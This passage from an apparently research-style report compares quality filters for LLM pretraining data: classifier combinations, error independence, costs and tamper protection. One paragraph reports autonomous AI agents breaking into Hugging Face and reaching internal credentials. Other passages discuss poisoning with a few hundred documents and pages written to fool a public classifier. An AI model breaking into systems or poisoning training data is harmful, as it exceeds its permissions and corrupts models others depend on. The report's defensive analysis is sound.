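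The known cases in text are much smaller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Common Crawl stored 564 distinct pages in the first half of 2026 from three sites that deliberately serve junk or false text to crawlers. Only 14 came from the service that produces fluent falsehoods. Two 2025 crawls had captured 36 pages from one of the junk sites, and the team found one of those pages in the part of FineWeb built from these crawls. Everyone who downloads that part gets the page, but a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model. Other sites may serve such text without announcing it, so the true numbers could be higher.

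A limited search turned up no documented case of anyone tampering with a public data filter. The closest event was in July 2026, when an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts both FineWeb-Edu's classifier and NVIDIA's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company later found no unauthorised change in the software it had shipped, but adds that the intruder may still have had the access to make one.

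## Whether using different filters helps, and what it costs

Combining several filters can keep about twice as much good text as using a single filter, with little or no loss in test scores. Using different filters may also protect models from shared blind spots, but this is less certain because filters built separately often make the same mistakes. Using several filters also costs money, and much of the benefit may go to people other than the developer who pays for it.

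### Three classifiers instead of one

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC is the best-documented case of using different filters. Su and colleagues scored every page with DCLM's classifier and two new ones, one trained on ratings from Mixtral and the other on ratings from Nemotron-340B. They converted each classifier's scores into ranks from 0 to 19, with about 5% of pages at each rank, and gave every page the highest of its three ranks. A page in the top 5% for DCLM's classifier got a 19 even if the other two ranked it near the bottom.

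They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, changing only the classifier that chose the web text.

| Classifier | Tokens rated high quality | Average score on nine tasks | Average without Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's | 8% | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM's | 11% | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| NVIDIA's, labels from Mixtral | 9% | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| NVIDIA's, labels from Nemotron | 14% | 58.0 | 61.0 |
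| DCLM's and both of NVIDIA's, combined | 25% | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The last column leaves out Social IQA, a three-option quiz about everyday social situations, because two results on it look odd. The models for DCLM's classifier and the classifier with Nemotron's labels scored 33.9% and 34.3%, about what guessing would give, while the other three scored about 46%. In a separate experiment, a model trained on the published DCLM dataset scored 45.6%, so DCLM's choice of text probably didn't cause the low score. Without this quiz, DCLM's classifier alone scores slightly higher than the combination.

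The combination therefore did not clearly produce a better model, but it found far more text of about the same quality, which is useful to a developer who is running out of good text. The extra text may also have helped its score, because all the models trained for equally long and those with smaller selections had to repeat their pages about two to three times as often. The evidence is thin, though, because Su and colleagues give only one score for each selection, with no estimate of the variation between runs. They also had the resources to try only one way of combining classifiers, with a single run taking about 41,000 H100 hours.

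Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM (2025) partly confirm the result in *GneissWeb*. They aimed to keep the best 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They combined DCLM's classifier with a new one, whose examples of good text were mostly written by Mixtral. They added two simple checks, one for readability and one for pages with an unusual number of tokens for their length. A page had to pass at least one classifier and at least one check.

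They compared this rule with a stricter one that required both classifiers to approve, and adjusted the cut-offs so that each version kept about 10 trillion tokens. Models trained on unfiltered FineWeb averaged 50.74, compared with 51.29 when both classifiers had to approve and 51.66 when either was enough. Accepting either classifier's approval was slightly better for the same amount of text, but the comparison doesn't include one classifier alone, so it can't show that two are better than one.

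In a longer run of 350 billion tokens, training on GneissWeb gave a score of 58.40 and training on DCLM-Baseline gave 61.36. DCLM-Baseline uses one strict classifier and is less than half the size of GneissWeb. A run of 350 billion tokens would not exhaust either dataset, so GneissWeb's extra text gave it no advantage.

Developers can also train a single classifier on examples from varied sources. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, drew examples of good text from five sources, including exam questions and instructions written by people. They tested the results in five languages and ranked the approaches on each test, with 1 as the best rank. A classifier trained on all the sources had an average rank of 2.52, compared with 2.91 for the best single source and 4.09 for text that no classifier had filtered. Two of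 the sources did worse on their own than no classifier, so choosing either one for the sake of variety would not have improved the results.

### What each way of combining filters protects against

Suppose three filters make mistakes independently. Each drops a useful page with probability 0.3 and admits a bad one with probability 0.02. The developer has to choose how many filters must approve a page before it enters the corpus.

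| Rule | Useful pages dropped | Bad pages admitted | Admitted out of 5,000 harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 30% | 2% | 100 |
| Any of the three approves | 2.7% | 5.9% | 294 |
| At least two approve | 21.6% | 0.12% | 6 |
| All three approve | 65.7% | 0.0008% | Almost none |

If one approval is enough, the developer loses a useful page only when all three filters wrongly reject it, which has a probability of 0.3³. But a bad page gets in if any of the three approves it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³. This rule therefore loses the least useful text but admits the most harmful text. In this example, it raises the number of harmful documents above the 250 that were enough to plant a simple effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Requiring two approvals loses less useful text and admits less harmful text than using a single filter, but it recovers much less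 useful text than requiring one approval.

NVIDIA's rule of taking the highest rank works like the second row of the table. An attacker could get a page a high rank by writing it to suit DCLM's public classifier, even if the other two classifiers ranked it low. NVIDIA also exempts high-scoring pages from the hand-written rules, which in tests of public pipelines removed most of the fluent false text. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by accepting any page that passes at least one quality filter, unless a separate filter for harmful text rejects it.

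Instead of combining the three filters, three developers could each use a different one.

| Arrangement | Useful pages missing from each corpus | Useful pages missing from all three | Bad pages in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the same filter | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Each uses a different filter | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0008% |
| All combine the three filters and keep what any approves | 2.7% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

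If all developers adopt the same combination of filters, each corpus is more complete, but any bad page it lets through gets into all of them. If they use different filters, each model still lacks 30% of the useful pages, and users have to find out which model learned about a given topic, such as dripping taps.

Most of the gain comes from the first few additional filters. With one filter in use, 30% of useful pages reach no developer. A second independent filter cuts this to 9%, a third to 2.7% and a fourth to 0.8%. Not every developer would need its own filter, as long as the few in use made independent mistakes.

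### Why independent mistakes are hard to get

Software engineers have long faced the same problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions vote on each answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that writing N independent versions costs around N times as much as writing one. The method can improve reliability only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

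*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions. According to Ganssle, editor of the engineering newsletter The Embedded Muse, each version went through a million automated tests, and the results ruled out independent failures at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than expected, so programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

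Some of their colleagues disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers stressed that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result does not mean that extra versions are useless. Three programs that sometimes fail together can still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than three that fail independently. The same caution applies to the 2.7% in the tables above.

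Independence is easier to test in filters than in the software that runs aircraft or power stations, because filters make mistakes often enough to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence when the failures in question must be extremely rare. To test filters, a team could have people pick out 1,000 useful pages without seeing any scores, run the three filters over them and count the pages that all three drop. If the filters' mistakes were independent, the count would be about 27. If it were 60, the filters would clearly share a weakness, and the team could study those pages as examples.

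#### Missing examples and bad luck in training

Cohen and colleagues separate two reasons why classifiers fail together. They define the conjunctive error of *k* classifiers on a case *x* as

*e*ₖ(*x*) = 1 if all *k* classifiers are wrong about *x*, and 0 otherwise.

The joint failure rate is how often a group of classifiers are all wrong about the same case. Researchers have asked whether someone with only one dataset can train *k* accurate classifiers with a low joint failure rate.

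Sometimes a classifier gets a case wrong because of random choices made during training, such as its starting weights. Training it again on the same data with new random choices will then often correct the mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods whose answer on *x* rarely changes when the data are redrawn but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the largest chance of such a change, and *q* the chance, below one half, that one classifier is wrong about *x*. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the data will be such that

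Pr(all *k* are wrong about *x*) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

If *q* is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the limit for three classifiers is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the datasets that somebody might draw.

In other cases, the dataset lacks the examples needed to get *x* right, and training again doesn't help because every new classifier lacks them too. Cohen and colleagues show that this can make extra data unavoidable. Suppose a developer wants the chance that all *k* classifiers fail on a given case to be at most γ. In the worst case, the developer needs *t* times as much data as one accurate classifier requires, where

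*t* = Ω(log(1/γ)).

This means *t* must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ. For example, if a rare kind of page makes up a share *p* of the web, the chance that a sample of *tn* pages contains none of them is (1 − *p*)^(*tn*). When *n* is 1/*p* and *t* is 1, this chance is about 37%. The developer needs about 4.6 times as many pages to reduce it to 1%, and about 6.9 times as many to reduce it to 0.1%.

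FineWeb-Edu's classifier and NVIDIA's two new ones were all trained on the same 460,000 pages. If those pages were a random sample, a kind of page that makes up one in 100,000 had about a 1% chance of being absent from it, and a kind that makes up one in a million had about a 63% chance.

The theorem assumes that the labels are correct. If Llama underrates practical advice, a larger sample with Llama's ratings will repeat the mistake, so the developer needs labels from another source to correct it.

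Sharing one component can make filters more likely to all drop the same page, even when everything else is separate. Suppose each of three filters uses an embedding model. With half of the available models, a filter drops 10% of pages about home repair, and with the other half it drops 50%. If each developer picks its own model at random, all three filters drop a given home-repair page with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they all use the same randomly chosen model, the probability is (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2, or 6.3%. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing such a component never lowers this probability if the remaining steps are independent.

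They also suggest splitting a fixed dataset and training each classifier on its own part. With fewer examples, each classifier may make slightly more mistakes, but the two will often share fewer mistakes than two copies of a classifier trained on all the data. This suggestion comes from theory.

### Which measure helps against which fault

Building a different filter is only one of several options, and some of the others cost much less.

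| Measure | Fault it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels | Bias in shared ratings | Gaps in a shared sample, and faults in shared rules or embedding models | Labelling and test models |
| Weighting pages instead of discarding them | Loss of useful text | Harmful text with a low score | Training on weaker text |
| Keeping a random share of low-scored text | Blind spots that nobody has noticed | Subjects with very few pages | Some junk in the corpus |
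| Publishing discarded pages with their scores | Omissions that outsiders can't see | Everything, until somebody uses the pages | Storage and hosting |
| Pinned and signed files | Tampering after release | Faults in the original file | Very little |

A developer that trains a filter on its own labels gets one that can score pages differently from everyone else's. Training the classifier takes relatively little compute. Messmer and colleagues did it in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, but computing embeddings for all their pages in 20 languages took about 4,000 H100 hours. The whole project, including the models they trained to test their choices, took about 152,000 H100 hours. Their English filter had a better average rank across nine tests, at 1.83 compared with 2.39 for DCLM and 2.44 for FineWeb-Edu.

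Weighting is attractive because a strict cut-off discards a lot of text that is nearly as good as the text it keeps. For each of the 20 ranks, Su and colleagues continued training a partly trained model for 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that rank. Pages at rank 19 clearly helped the most, but the differences among ranks 12 to 18 were marginal. Those seven ranks, which could easily include the plumber's page, hold about 58% of the tokens.

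For a later run of 15 trillion tokens, the team used the top three of its five quality levels in the first phase and only the top level in the second, so pages with middling scores still had some influence on the model. A small model with limited training time gains less from including those pages, because each weak page takes the place of a better one.

A developer doesn't need to know what a filter gets wrong to keep a random sample of the pages it rejects. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all pages and the developer adds a random 1% of the rest. The added pages make up about 8% of the corpus. If the filter rejects all 10,000 pages on some subject, about 100 of them survive, and another developer who draws a separate random sample will mostly get a different 100. But only about one page would survive from a subject with 100 pages. The sample would also include about 1% of the rejected harmful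 text, so the developer should check it for harm separately. People can also read part of the sample to learn what the filter discards.

If a developer publishes the discarded pages with their scores, others can choose a different cut-off or look for blind spots in the filter without repeating the earlier steps. RedPajama-V2, which Gohari and colleagues describe as 30 trillion tokens with quality annotations and no filtering applied, is a large-scale example. Hosting so much text is expensive, but a list of page addresses and scores would take far less space and still let outsiders inspect the decisions. Publishing this data doesn't change any model by itself, and a developer who applies a new cut-off to one classifier's scores still relies on that classifier's ranking of pages.

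Signing adds to the protection of pinning. The filter's owner signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the download page could replace a checksum, but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Signatures take almost no work to make and check, so developers have little reason not to use them. A signature proves only where the file came from, so a signed classifier can still be biased.

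### Who pays for variety

Using a different filter may not be worthwhile for any one developer, even if variety benefits everyone together. Suppose ten developers use the same filter, and switching to a different one would cost any of them 5 units. A developer who switches gains 2 units from a better product. The switch is also worth 1 unit to the users of each of the other nine developers, because those users can turn to a second model when their usual one fails. The total benefit is 11 units, more than twice the cost, but the developer who switches loses 3.

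The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model face a similar problem. Developers of language models may also be unable to show customers or investors any benefit from the money spent, because the usual benchmarks may not test the knowledge in the restored pages.

A developer's own gain is sometimes enough to justify building a new filter, most obviously when the filter makes training much more efficient. Reflection's in-house classifier for Beam reached the same loss as DCLM's with about 26% less computation. If a new filter took 152,000 H100 hours to develop, as much as Messmer and colleagues' whole project, a saving of that size would make up for those hours once training with the old filter would have taken about 590,000 hours. With a saving of only 5%, the threshold would be about 3 million hours. The 26% saving and the development time come from different projects, so this is only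 a rough guide, but it may explain why large developers build their own filters and small ones don't. One of Messmer and colleagues' test models took about 1,100 hours to train, less than a hundredth of the time used by the whole project.

A shortage of text also gives developers a reason to combine filters. A developer who plans to train on 15 trillion tokens benefits when three classifiers together find more than twice as much good text as DCLM's does alone. NVIDIA also wanted new classifiers so that it could avoid the licence problem with Llama's ratings. Both reasons apply even if the developer doesn't care whether other companies' models have the same gaps.

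Whether developers benefit from training their own filter depends partly on the language. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so badly on Portuguese that anyone building a Portuguese corpus has good reason to train a new one. But languages with little good text may have too few examples to train a reliable classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports that a classifier trained on many languages often did better than single-language classifiers, and matched or beat them for low-resource languages. Developers working in these languages may gain more from sharing a filter than from having their own.

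Developers acting in their own interest are least likely to pay for measures that mainly help others, such as publishing rejected pages or keeping a filter that is different but no better. Public money can pay for some of these measures. Messmer and colleagues had a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published their embeddings, so nobody has to spend the 4,000 hours again. Another team can train a different filter on them with very little computing. But all such filters would depend on the same embedding model, which reads only the first 512 tokens of a page.
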